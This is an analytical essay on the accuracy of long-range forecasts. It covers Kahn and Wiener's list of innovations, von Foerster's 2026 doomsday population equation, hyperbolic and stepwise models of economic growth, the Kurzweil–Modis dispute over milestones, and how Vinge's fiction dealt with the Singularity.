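In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the British science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke sorted the mistakes of past forecasters into two kinds. A failure of nerve occurs when forecasters have the relevant facts but refuse to accept what they imply. In a chapter reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), he cites the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who "proved" that flight was impossible when all the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. A failure of imagination occurs when the decisive facts have not yet been discovered and forecasters do not allow for them. Clarke's example is the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who declared in 1835 that people would never know what the stars are made of. Within a few decades, astronomers were finding out by splitting starlight into its colors.

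Guarding against one of these failures does little to prevent the other, because Newcomb trusted existing knowledge too little and Comte trusted it too much. Someone who accepts the startling result of extending an exponential curve avoids a failure of nerve, but may be assuming that nothing outside the graph will change the trend.

Clarke also divided inventions into ones people had long expected and ones nobody had foreseen. Rule Forty Two's *Welcome to the Future* gives his examples. Galileo could have imagined a helicopter, but a nuclear reactor or a radar installation would have baffled him. Clarke's expected inventions include cars, submarines and telephones, but also levitation, telepathy and immortality. An idea can thus be familiar for centuries without anyone being able to predict whether it will work.

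Critics can accuse forecasters of a failure of nerve before anyone knows whether the caution was justified. In 1996 the US Air Force released a 3,300-page study of possible worlds in 2025, produced by more than 200 participants. Broderick complained that none of its six scenarios included truly discontinuous technologies, even though the planners had consulted experts on nanotechnology, the hoped-for engineering of matter atom by atom. No factories of that kind had appeared by the end of 2025, so the planners were right to be cautious on this point.

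Clarke's cases cannot show which failure is more common, or how often forecasters avoid both, because he chose famous errors. Nobody collects the many correct predictions that something would not work. A fairer test would score every forecast on a list made before the outcomes were known.

### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published such a list in 1967. Their book *The Year 2000* named one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002) used a panel to score all of them in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight experts from various scientific fields independently rated each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable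 prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant "not yet", and a 5 meant the expert wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

About 45 percent passed. The panel gave its best and worst ratings to these forecasts:

| Best rated | Worst rated |
|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication, both local and worldwide | Human hibernation for months or years |
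| Pervasive business use of computers | Nuclear explosives for mining, excavation and power |
| Satellite broadcasts direct to homes | Cheap, reasonably effective ground-based missile defense |
| Many uses for lasers and masers | Human hibernation for hours or days |

The pass mark was strict. A forecast failed if seven judges gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, for an average of 2.125. But some forecasts, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit, were so vague that almost any outcome might satisfy them. The overall figure still seems sound, because the futurist Andy Hines reviewed the list himself and judged that 49 percent had clearly occurred by 2000, with another 25 percent close.

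A score of 45 percent could be impressive for bold forecasts 33 years ahead, and Muehlhauser notes that nobody asked other experts in 1967 for comparison. But the score was far below the confidence Kahn and Wiener had stated. They wrote that for each innovation one could find responsible opinion arguing "a great likelihood", and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95 percent of cases. For a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, they would have accepted odds of up to five to one, a probability of 83 percent. Muehlhauser infers that they put the main hundred above 83 percent. Their calibration, the match between stated probabilities and results, was very poor, although they also said the book did not attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

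Albright grouped the forecasts into nine fields. The panel judged about 80 percent of those in computers and communication correct, but half or fewer in every other field, including transportation, health, materials and defense. Albright attributes the difference to the sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost that computing and communication already had in 1967. The wording of the best-rated forecast fits this explanation, because it predicted cheap communication without specifying the technology, saying only that it might "perhaps" use satellites, lasers and light pipes.

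This is good evidence that trends can help with forecasts over three decades, but it comes from one field, and Albright proposed the explanation after seeing which field's forecasts did well. Transport is evidence against relying on trends. Kay argues that anyone in 1966 who projected the historical pace of change in transport, materials and medicines would have expected far more than happened. Kahn and Wiener expected personal flying platforms and giant supersonic jets. Albright's advice to look for sustained trends could therefore have led a forecaster in 1967 to trust predictions about aircraft as well as computers.

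Some forecasters were right about what engineers could build but wrong about what people would accept. The United States tested nuclear explosives for excavation in the 1960s, but the program ended in the 1970s after objections to its cost and fallout. Kay gives another example, automated grocery stores, which he considered feasible but unwanted.

The list also tests only half of Popper's claim. Scoring it shows how many expected innovations failed to arrive, but Popper was concerned with new knowledge that nobody expects. Measuring that would require listing the most important innovations of 1967 to 2000 and checking how many Kahn and Wiener had named. Kay points out one large omission, even in their best field. They foresaw fast data processing and perhaps two-way pocket phones, but they expected people to use terminals connected to a huge central computer and did not foresee that miniaturization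 would give people their own computers.

A wider comparison also suggests that trends and expert judgment are useful for different purposes. Fye (2013) examined nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate and were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen.

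### Watching whatever is about to peak

A forecaster who relies on capabilities must still choose which ones to follow. Alexander Chislenko, a writer on technology and the future, argued in a 1998 discussion of Vinge's Singularity that people choose badly. He said they first watched the population explosion, then turned to energy use when population growth slowed. When energy use slowed too, they turned to expansion into space, but moved on to computer memory and speed before that expansion had time to slow. Chislenko thought people always pay most attention to quantities that are about to peak, because those trends are the most exciting at the time, and forget that they were just as excited about earlier ones. He recalled calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

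S-curves give Chislenko's point some support. On the pond with room for 10,000 lily pads, the largest weekly gain comes in the seventh week, when about 1,700 new pads appear and the pond passes half full. Someone who judges importance by the size of the latest gain will be most impressed that week, though every later week adds fewer pads. True exponential growth has no such peak, because each week's gain is larger than the last.

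Chislenko's remark also implies that quantities chosen for their spectacular past growth will make trends look more reliable than they generally are. Farmer and Lafond's tests have a mild form of this problem, since they excluded technologies that were not clearly improving.

The accuracy of a computing forecast can depend heavily on which measure it extrapolates. Processor clock speed, the number of basic steps a chip takes each second, doubled roughly every two years in the 1990s, then almost stopped rising around 2005. Chip designers put several processors on each chip instead, and the amount of computation a dollar could buy kept growing. A forecaster who extrapolated clock speed in 1998 would have missed the slowdown seven years later, which did not bring a similar break in computation per dollar.

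## Growth that accelerates: exponential, hyperbolic and Kurzweil's law

Transistors and solar panels became cheaper by a roughly constant percentage a year. Many writers on the Singularity have a faster pattern in mind, in which the percentage itself keeps rising. Some formulas with this property reach infinity on a definite date. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, as they do any point where a function stops having a finite value.

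### How a formula reaches infinity

One equation covers both steady and accelerating growth:

*dN/dt* = *aN*^(1+*k*)

Here *N* is the size of the growing quantity, *dN/dt* is how fast it grows, and *a* is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by *N* gives the percentage growth rate, *aN*^*k*, so *k* measures how strongly that rate depends on size. If *k* is 0, the rate is always *a*, and if *k* is 1, the rate doubles whenever *N* doubles.

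When *k* is 0, the solution is *N* = *N*₀*e*^(*at*), where *N*₀ is the starting size. This is exponential growth, and it gives a finite number for every date. When *k* is above 0, collecting the *N*s on one side and integrating gives

*N*^(−*k*) = *N*₀^(−*k*) − *akt*

The right side falls in a straight line as time passes, so it must reach zero. The left side, 1/*N*^*k*, approaches zero only as *N* grows without limit. The time to infinity is therefore 1/(*akN*₀^*k*), or 1/(*kr*), where *r* is the initial growth rate. The table shows this time for a quantity that now grows at 2 percent a year.

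| *k* | Growth rate after one doubling | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | never |
| 0.1 | 2.1% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 2.8% | 100 |
| 1 | 4.0% | 50 |

The last row shows hyperbolic growth. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25. Each takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years.

Adding even slight feedback to exponential growth produces a singular date, when the solution reaches infinity. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) solves this mixed case. If a quantity grows at 2 percent a year and feedback initially adds a hundredth of that, for a total of 2.02 percent, the solution reaches infinity after about 231 years. No ordinary data could distinguish 2.02 percent from 2, so we cannot tell from a short record whether growth has a singular date, just as we cannot tell the ceiling of an S-curve from early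 data. The solution also assumes weak feedback, but the feedback strengthens as the quantity grows, so the formula fails before it reaches infinity.

The writers who borrowed the word "singularity" differed over how literally to take it. Vinge said he did not mean that anything would become infinite, while Broderick expected progress to approach a vertical asymptote, which Moore's law alone could not produce.

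### A date for infinite population

In the best-known forecast of this kind, *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) argued that human populations grow differently from those of fruit flies in a milk bottle. Flies compete for food and space, so a larger population grows more slowly and its numbers follow an S-curve. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural hazards. If so, the growth rate would rise with the number of people.

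The three worked in the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the curve that fitted them best:

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

In the general equation, this corresponds to a *k* of about 1.01. The estimates typically differed from the curve by 7 percent. The year 2026.87 had a stated margin of error of 5.5 years either way. It falls in mid-November 2026, and the paper's full title names Friday the 13th. Yakovenko (2025) writes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the day was von Foerster's birthday and the choice was a joke.

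Under the formula, the doubling time is about half the time remaining. (The paper prints 0.445, but its own equations give 0.50.) In 1960, with 67 years left, this meant the population would double in about 34 years and again in the next 17.

Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that people would not starve, because technology had kept up with population for a hundred generations and could be trusted to do so for three more. Their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" instead. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not believe in an infinite population and used the equation to draw attention to the problem. The von Foerster paper calls for a "peoplo-stat", a way of holding population steady by cutting families to just over two children.

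The table compares the equation with United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Equation | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| July 2026 | 479 | 8.3 |

The last figure in the right-hand column is a UN projection, which Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives as 8.30 billion, growing at 0.83 percent a year. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the number at 8.2 billion. The forecast is too high even within its margin of error. If the population were to become infinite in 2032, the latest date in the range, the equation would still give about 31 billion people for July 2026.

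For more than thirty years, the equation's predictions looked too low. Stuart Umpleby's list of follow-ups includes a 1987 piece in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". During the 1970s and 1980s, the equation was more accurate than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026).

Sources disagree about when von Foerster's equation failed. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) cites the historian Alan MacEachern, who says population began to fall short of the equation's predictions around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that population was still ahead of them in 1994. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) reports that the divergence was already evident in the late 1970s.

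The equation's growth rate largely explains the disagreement. It equals 0.99 divided by the years remaining, which was 1.9 percent in 1975 and rises every year. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and had fallen below the equation's rate by about 1975. But the actual population was then half a billion above the equation's total, and the two didn't meet until the mid-1990s. Anyone who checked only the totals would have noticed the change about twenty years late.

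A constant growth rate would have given a much better forecast. At 2 percent a year, the 3 billion people of 1960 would have become about 11 billion by mid-2026, which is a third too high. The hyperbola's forecast is too high by a factor of nearly 60.

The length of the record also made the forecast look safer than it was. Von Foerster and colleagues pointed out that they were extrapolating only 4 percent beyond their last observation in time, but nearly all the growth on their curve lay beyond their data. Population on that curve doubled only about five times between the year 0 and 1958, then infinitely many times in the 69 years before it became infinite.

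### Why the fit held and then failed

The economist Michael Kremer gave the standard explanation of the long acceleration in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). It has two steps:

1. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea without using it up. Technology therefore improves at a rate proportional to the number of people.
2. For most of history, better technology fed more people instead of making each person richer. Population therefore grew in step with technology.

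Together these make the growth rate of population proportional to population, which is the general equation with *k* equal to 1. Kremer's economic argument thus gives nearly the same exponent as the curve fitted in the 1960 paper.

Kremer also looked for evidence beyond the shape of one curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated several populations for roughly ten thousand years. If more people produce more ideas, the larger populations should have advanced faster. By 1500, the connected lands of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in that order. On small Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the population had died out. This ranking fits the theory, but there are only five cases, and the places also differed in crops, animals and climate.

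The second step stopped holding in the twentieth century. As people became richer, they had fewer children, so better technology raised incomes instead of adding people at an ever faster rate. Kremer modeled this by letting population growth rise with income at first and then fall. The first step may well still hold, but the failure of the second was enough to end the acceleration.

The demographer Dean Spears makes a related objection in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). Population boomed mainly because sanitation, better nutrition and an understanding of germs helped more children survive. A death rate can fall only so far, so this was a single large gain that could not keep accelerating. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says von Foerster described population growth correctly just as his description stopped being accurate.

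The equation would have failed even if people had gone on wanting large families. Hardly any country has sustained natural growth above 4 percent a year, because pregnancy takes nine months and children take years to become parents. The growth rate predicted by the equation passed 4 percent in about 2002 and reached 14 percent in 2020. Critics of the paper pointed out this limit early on, so they could have calculated the latest date by which the equation would fail without foreseeing contraception or the spread of education.

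Von Foerster and colleagues thought the birth rate would have to be cut by about half. Global fertility has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level, without any central "peoplo-stat". Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, estimate that women will have at most 2.19 children each in 2026, while a stable population needs about 2.20. They consider the gap small enough to be a measurement error, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. The population is still growing because the large generations of earlier decades are now having children and older people are living longer.

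In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, Fernández-Villaverde (2026) attributes the decline in fertility to modern life, which makes it easier to have no children and harder to have a third, but calls this explanation speculative. Nobody has established why fertility is falling in so many different countries, so the new trend may be as hard to extrapolate as the old one.

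### A new fit that ends in a peak

Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, refitted the population curve with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/*N* against time, where *N* is the population, because this makes hyperbolic growth easy to recognize. If *N* is a constant divided by the time remaining until the singular date, 1/*N* falls in a straight line and reaches zero on that date.

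The line is nearly straight only from about 1700 to 2000, and it points to 2030, close to the original date. Before 1700, population followed a slower curve that would have led to only about 0.8 billion people today. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels. He supports this by showing that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in proportion to population over the next three centuries. The original paper had treated two thousand years as a single process, but this fit has a structural break around 1700.

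After 2000, the points bend away from the line and 1/*N* stays above zero. To describe this, Yakovenko borrows a formula from quantum physics:

1/*N* = √((2030 − *t*)² + 32²) / *C*

In years far from 2030, the 32 has little effect and the growth is hyperbolic. Near 2030, the 32 keeps 1/*N* from reaching zero, so *N* reaches a maximum instead of infinity. Yakovenko concludes that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. He suggests that acceleration had to end once the time scale of growth became as short as a human life.

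The peak he forecasts is much earlier than those of demographers.

| Forecast | Year of peak | Population at peak |
|---|---|---|
| Yakovenko | 2030 | 8.23 billion |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | about 2056 | about 9 billion |
| United Nations, 2024 revision | 2084 | 10.29 billion |
| U.S. Census Bureau | 2092 | 10.6 billion |

The UN's population figure for July 2026 is already above Yakovenko's maximum of 8.23 billion. The World Bank data he used run slightly lower, but they show 8.062 billion people in 2023. With growth of 0.8 percent a year, they would also have passed 8.23 billion in early 2026. His predicted peak in 2030 therefore looks too early and too low.

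The steep decline comes from the formula, whose curve is symmetrical around its peak, so population must fall as quickly after 2030 as it rose before. Nothing in the data from before the peak supports that symmetry, and the formula contains no information about births, deaths or ages. Yakovenko allows that the peak may come a decade or two later. The fit is good evidence that hyperbolic growth has ended, but it is of little help in predicting what will replace it.

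Demographers have also had trouble forecasting population. Between 2015 and 2024, the UN lowered its projection for 2100 from 11.21 billion people to 10.18 billion. Qazinform reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick regard this as part of a pattern of downward revisions. Still, a revision of about a billion people in an 85-year projection is small compared with the hyperbola's error.

### Economic growth as a series of steps

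Population stopped following the curve, but economic output might still be accelerating. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) that the acceleration came in steps. In each mode, output grew at a roughly constant rate until a new way of life replaced the old one. The economy doubled about every 230,000 years when people hunted, every 900 years when they farmed, and every 15 years under modern industry.

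The economy grew about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 60 times faster under industry than under farming. If another change produced a similar jump, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson thought a new mode of growth might appear within the next century but called the evidence for this weak. It rests on only two transitions, and the size of each depends on uncertain estimates of the distant past.

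It matters to a forecaster whether growth follows a smooth hyperbola or a series of steps. On a hyperbola, growth should already be speeding up, which anyone can check. In Hanson's account, which has steps, growth can stay at 3 percent for a century and then change abruptly when someone invents the basis of a new growth mode. The current trend would give little warning of the change, and the date would depend on the kind of invention that Broderick and Popper thought nobody could foresee.

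David Roodman tested the hyperbola in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Earlier models treated departures from the curve as measurement errors, but Roodman added random shocks that permanently change the economy's path, much as Farmer and Lafond did for the costs of technologies. He fitted the model to twelve thousand years of estimated world output and found a *k* of about 0.55, which means that each doubling of output tended to raise the growth rate by about 46 percent. In half of the model's simulated futures, output reached infinity by 2047.

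Recent growth does not fit that date well. With *k* at 0.55 and infinity in 2047, the smooth equation implies that world output should now be growing by about 9 percent a year, but it has grown by about 3 percent a year since 2023. Starting from 3 percent, the same equation reaches infinity in about 2087, and only if the old acceleration resumes. Roodman recognized that growth had been slow since the 1970s compared with the model's predictions. He did not take the infinity literally, and concluded that the long-run economy may be less stable than a few generations of steady growth suggest. When he added natural resources that production could use up, the modeled economy could also collapse.

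The data for such fits are poor. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that estimates of output for most of history are close to guesses, and that a few successive periods of exponential growth could explain them about as well as a hyperbola. Many of the early figures are also just population estimates multiplied by an income near subsistence, so an economic curve built from them largely repeats the population curve and provides little independent evidence of acceleration.

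William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2018, avoided the ancient data. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper published in a journal in 2021, he asked how modern economic statistics would change if computing were about to cause explosive growth. The answer depends on how easily cheap information can replace other consumer goods and other inputs to production.

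Suppose information goods make up 10 percent of the economy and grow by 20 percent a year, while everything else, including housing, food and nursing, grows by 1 percent. Total growth is then 2.9 percent. If people replace other goods with information until it makes up half of the economy, total growth rises to 10.5 percent. But if information becomes so cheap that its share falls to 5 percent, total growth drops to about 2 percent, even if information goods still grow by 20 percent a year, because the slow-growing goods make up the other 95 percent.

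Nordhaus therefore looked for signs of substitution. He checked whether consumers were spending a rising share of their money on the goods whose prices fell fastest. For producers, his tests included whether productivity was accelerating and whether capital was taking a larger share of income. Most of the tests came out against an approaching singularity. Capital's share of income had risen, and so had information technology's share of capital, but even these trends would take many decades to produce rapid growth.

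This approach is better than fitting one long curve because it identifies a cause and measures whether that cause is getting stronger. But the data end before the surge of investment in AI data centers that began in 2023. That investment should raise information technology's share of capital, one of the few measures that already pointed toward acceleration. World output had not accelerated by 2025, but investment could shift years before output does.

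### Kurzweil's law

Kurzweil bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In a 2001 essay of that name, he argued that each generation of technology provides better tools for making the next, and that success attracts more money and talent. He concluded that progress accelerates, and that the acceleration itself increases.

In the mathematical model accompanying the essay, knowledge makes computers faster, and faster computers add to knowledge. This feedback alone gives exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds spending that also grows exponentially, which gives a double exponential, where the growth rate itself rises by a constant percentage a year. The doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and the curve stays finite on every date. On a hyperbola, the growth rate rises with the size already reached, and both go to infinity at a finite date.

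In the essay, Kurzweil also claims that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The figure follows from assuming that the rate doubles every decade and counting each decade at its final rate. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is closer to 15,000 years. The larger problem is that progress as a whole has no unit. Nobody can say whether antibiotics were two or ten times as much progress as the railroad, so nobody can measure how quickly the rate doubles.

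Kurzweil's case is much better for computing, which does have a unit of measurement. He plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 could buy from 1900 onward, across mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and chips. By his account, the doubling time fell from about three years in the early twentieth century to about one year by its end.

Two later studies weaken the claim that this acceleration follows a law. Nordhaus's 2007 history of computing costs shows a large break around the Second World War, with slow progress before it and very fast progress after. A smooth curve drawn through such a break looks like steady acceleration. In 2022 the research group Epoch AI examined 470 graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, sold between 2006 and 2021, and found that computation per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. Growth remained exponential and very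 fast, but the doubling time was no longer shrinking.

Kurzweil explains the long curve as a stack of S-curves, as Vinge did in 1995. But stacking S-curves does not by itself make the growth rate rise. If a new technology arrives every ten years with a ceiling ten times higher than the last, the total grows tenfold per decade, which is ordinary exponential growth.

For growth to accelerate, either the jumps must get larger or the gaps between them must get shorter. If the first gap lasts 10 years and each later one is 80 percent as long as the one before (8 years, 6.4 years and so on), the gaps add up to only 50 years. An endless series of new technologies would have to arrive within those 50 years. Gaps that shrink by a constant percentage thus lead to a singularity in the mathematical sense, which Kurzweil says he does not expect. To avoid one, the gaps would have to stop shrinking that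 way at some point.

### The dispute over milestones

Kurzweil drew a chart of major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, to show that acceleration is much older than computing. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, with billions of years between early events and decades between recent ones.

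Anyone who makes such a chart must choose which events to include. People remember recent events in more detail, and a list that includes both the telephone and the personal computer may omit equally important inventions from the Stone Age. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who found a similar pattern in 2007, warned that it might reflect how people remember the past more than the past itself.

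Kurzweil replied by combining fifteen lists from different sources, including encyclopedias and scientists who had no interest in proving the law. The lists differed on particular events, but the gaps between events shrank in all of them. This makes it unlikely that Kurzweil picked the events to fit the line. It does not remove the bias toward recent events, because everyone who made the lists was looking back from around the late twentieth century and could have erred in the same way.

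Kevin Kelly separately objected in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) that the chart measures time backward from the present, so the line runs toward the present whenever someone draws it. Suppose people in any era remember one great event from 1,000 years ago, another from 500 years ago, another from 250 and so on. A chart drawn in 1900 would show the gaps shrinking toward 1900, and one drawn in 2000 would show them shrinking toward 2000. If events were really accelerating toward 2045, charts drawn in any year should point to 2045.

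This objection is persuasive for the last few centuries but less so for the whole span, since few biologists would say that the first two billion years of life contained as many major changes as the last half billion. Change probably did accelerate somewhat over that time. But the acceleration occurred in several unrelated processes, from the evolution of cells to the spread of writing, so a line drawn through all of them is weak evidence about the next thirty years.

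Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, had assembled many of the lists that Kurzweil used. In a 2002 paper, he grouped events from thirteen lists into 28 milestones. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brought multiplied by the time until the next one, then assumed that all 28 were equally important. If the gap after one milestone was half as long as the gap after another, the first therefore counted as twice as much change. The acceleration in his results depends entirely on the gaps, and thus on which events the lists included.

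Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to these milestones and preferred the S-curve, which implied that change had already reached its maximum rate and would slow during the twenty-first century. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he objected that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of an S-curve for an exponential, and that the choice of milestones was too subjective to support such a precise law. Kurzweil answers S-curve arguments by saying that each S-curve describes a single technology, and that the physical limits on computation are so distant that new technologies can continue the trend for most of this century.

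The milestones cannot settle this. S-curves fitted while growth is still under way tend to underestimate the ceiling, so Modis may have placed the peak too early. His forecast also relies on the subjective choices he criticizes in Kurzweil's.

Modis later calculated that if the exponential had continued, about five milestones comparable to the transistor, the structure of DNA or the internet should have appeared in the first two decades of this century. He could find none. This counts against Kurzweil less than it seems to, because it can take decades to recognize a milestone. The first transistor in 1947 attracted little public attention, and in 1967 few people would have listed the research that led to the internet among the great events of history. A list of milestones from 2000 to 2020 may look different in 2050, when people will know what came of the machine-learning methods of those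 years.

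## The Singularity as a problem for science fiction writers

Vinge encountered the Singularity as a story he could not write long before he named or dated it. In 1962, as a high school senior, he wanted to write about the first man to have a direct link between his mind and a computer. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001), he recalls describing the plot to his younger sister, who found it dull except for the chimpanzee that scientists used to test the equipment. He therefore wrote the chimpanzee's story first and planned to write the "important" one, with a human hero, after the first had made him famous. John W. Campbell, the most influential magazine editor in American science fiction, bought the chimpanzee story for *Analog* and printed it in 1966 as "Bookworm, Run!"

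The chimpanzee, Norman Simmons, lives in a secret government complex of tunnels under northern Michigan. Scientists have linked his brain to a powerful computer. Through an oversight, the computer still has access to the archive of everything the US government knows. Within six weeks, Norman has copied nearly all of it, about 10¹⁵ bits. He recalls the passwords to hidden doors, takes off in a stolen plane, and correctly guesses that a Soviet spy ring is at work nearby.

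Readers can follow Norman because Vinge limits him. Norman has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old, takes his plans from adventure stories, and his mind breaks down when he gets too far from his computer. After soldiers catch him, the general in charge warns that nobody could outthink a human with the same equipment. Then the general learns that the Soviets have wired a dog to a computer and that one of their leaders intends to be next. He decides that the United States must enhance a human first, and the story ends just before anyone does.

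Vinge never wrote the sequel to "Bookworm, Run!", but he once tried "something similar". Campbell rejected it in a letter that began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) calls the rejected story a proposed sequel, but Vinge says only that it was similar. He doesn't quote the rest of the letter, so Campbell's reasons are unknown. Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He adds that a writer could also show a superman who has become senile, as one television comedy did.

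The lesson stayed with him because he had tried to write "a straightforward extrapolation of technology", not something incomprehensible, and found himself falling "over an abyss".

### The 1982 panel and the *Omni* article

Vinge first used the term "singularity" in this sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In the Lightspeed interview *Vernor Vinge*, he says that only the name was new, since the idea of superhuman machines went back at least to the 1950s. He was thinking of a black hole, because an outside observer can learn only a few facts about one. Earlier inventions also had unexpected consequences, but people could understand them. Vinge thought that someone could explain the twenty-first century to Mark Twain in a day or two but could never explain it to a goldfish.

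Vinge, himself a science fiction writer, published the argument in *Omni* in January 1983, in a piece of about 900 words. He wrote that the singularity "already haunts a number of science-fiction writers" and makes it impossible to extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, according to the text in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. He added that anyone who wants to set a story more than a century ahead "needs a nuclear war in between" so that the world stays intelligible.

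Vinge included the war to set technology back. He assumed that if progress continued, superhuman minds would arrive well within a century, long before people could travel between the stars. In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, he said this spoiled the stories he most wanted to write, about interstellar empires and vast stretches of time. A big enough disaster would leave a mixture of old and new technologies that a writer could describe.

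Vinge later gave reasons, however, to think that a war would not keep the future intelligible for long. He told Lightspeed that if some people survived a collapse, parts of the world could regain the technology of 1800 to 1900 within a lifetime, because the survivors would know what was possible and could mine the ruins for metal. If they then took as long as people did the first time to get from 1900 to the 1980s, the war would have delayed the Singularity by perhaps 150 years. A writer who wanted a galactic empire would need a long series of wars or some other explanation for the delay.

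Writers also had the more ordinary problem of keeping up with technological change. Vinge told Salon (1999) that in the early 1960s he could easily think of ideas that would not come true for 20 or 30 years, but that it had become very hard to keep up. This difficulty comes from the speed of change and does not require superhuman minds. A novel that takes three years to write and publish can be out of date when it comes out, even if every reader would understand the changes it failed to predict.

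### Ways around the problem

An older solution was to kill the superhuman character. The American science fiction writer Ted Chiang traces it in *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents* (2025), an essay on J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), which critics generally consider the first novel about superhuman intelligence. Its hero, Victor Stott, a boy with an enormous head, dies before he can do much. The hero of Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935) lives longer and founds a colony of people like himself, but they choose to die when the world's governments turn against them. Killing the hero works when the superhuman mind belongs to one person, but it is little use once writers imagine a whole civilization of such minds.

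Vinge skips over the Singularity in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). His characters have a device that encloses people in a sphere where time stops, so they notice no difference between a moment inside and a million years. Some people who entered these spheres before the twenty-third century come out to find the Earth empty. The survivors travel forward together, about 50 million years in all, and argue about whether the rest of humanity rose to some higher existence or was exterminated. The plot is a murder mystery in which a detective must find out who sabotaged one of the group's jumps, leaving a leader behind to live out her life alone in ordinary time. Ramshackle Vampire's *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012) praises the novel for showing geological change on a human scale, including new species and a slower rotation of the Earth. Vinge could describe a world 50 million years away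 in detail because evolution and geology, rather than superhuman minds, had shaped it. He had to leave blank only the period in which such minds might have been at work.

Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) limits intelligence by a law of nature that divides the galaxy into zones. The review site The Alexandrian describes four, from the center outward. In the Unthinking Depths, even human-level thought is impossible. In the Slow Zone, which includes the Earth, nothing can travel faster than light. The Beyond allows faster-than-light ships and has the busy interstellar trade of traditional space adventure. Superhuman minds flourish in the Transcend. Human researchers at the edge of the Transcend open an ancient archive and release a hostile mind. One ship escapes inward to a planet inhabited by the Tines, a medieval species that resembles dogs. A single Tine has no more than an animal's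 intelligence, but a pack of several forms one person. Vinge says he was lucky to have chosen dogs, because readers already knew how they behave singly and in packs.

Vinge calls the zones a "magical assumption" that let him tell stories about distant futures, but he also treated the Slow Zone as a serious scenario for a future in which the Singularity never came. In 1999, Prometheus, the journal of a society for libertarian science fiction, asked him whether the Slow Zone's gloom was a narrative device or a realistic view. He replied that the great unknown was whether hardware would keep improving. If it leveled off and nobody achieved superhuman intelligence, he thought the societies of the Slow Zone were about as good as things could get.

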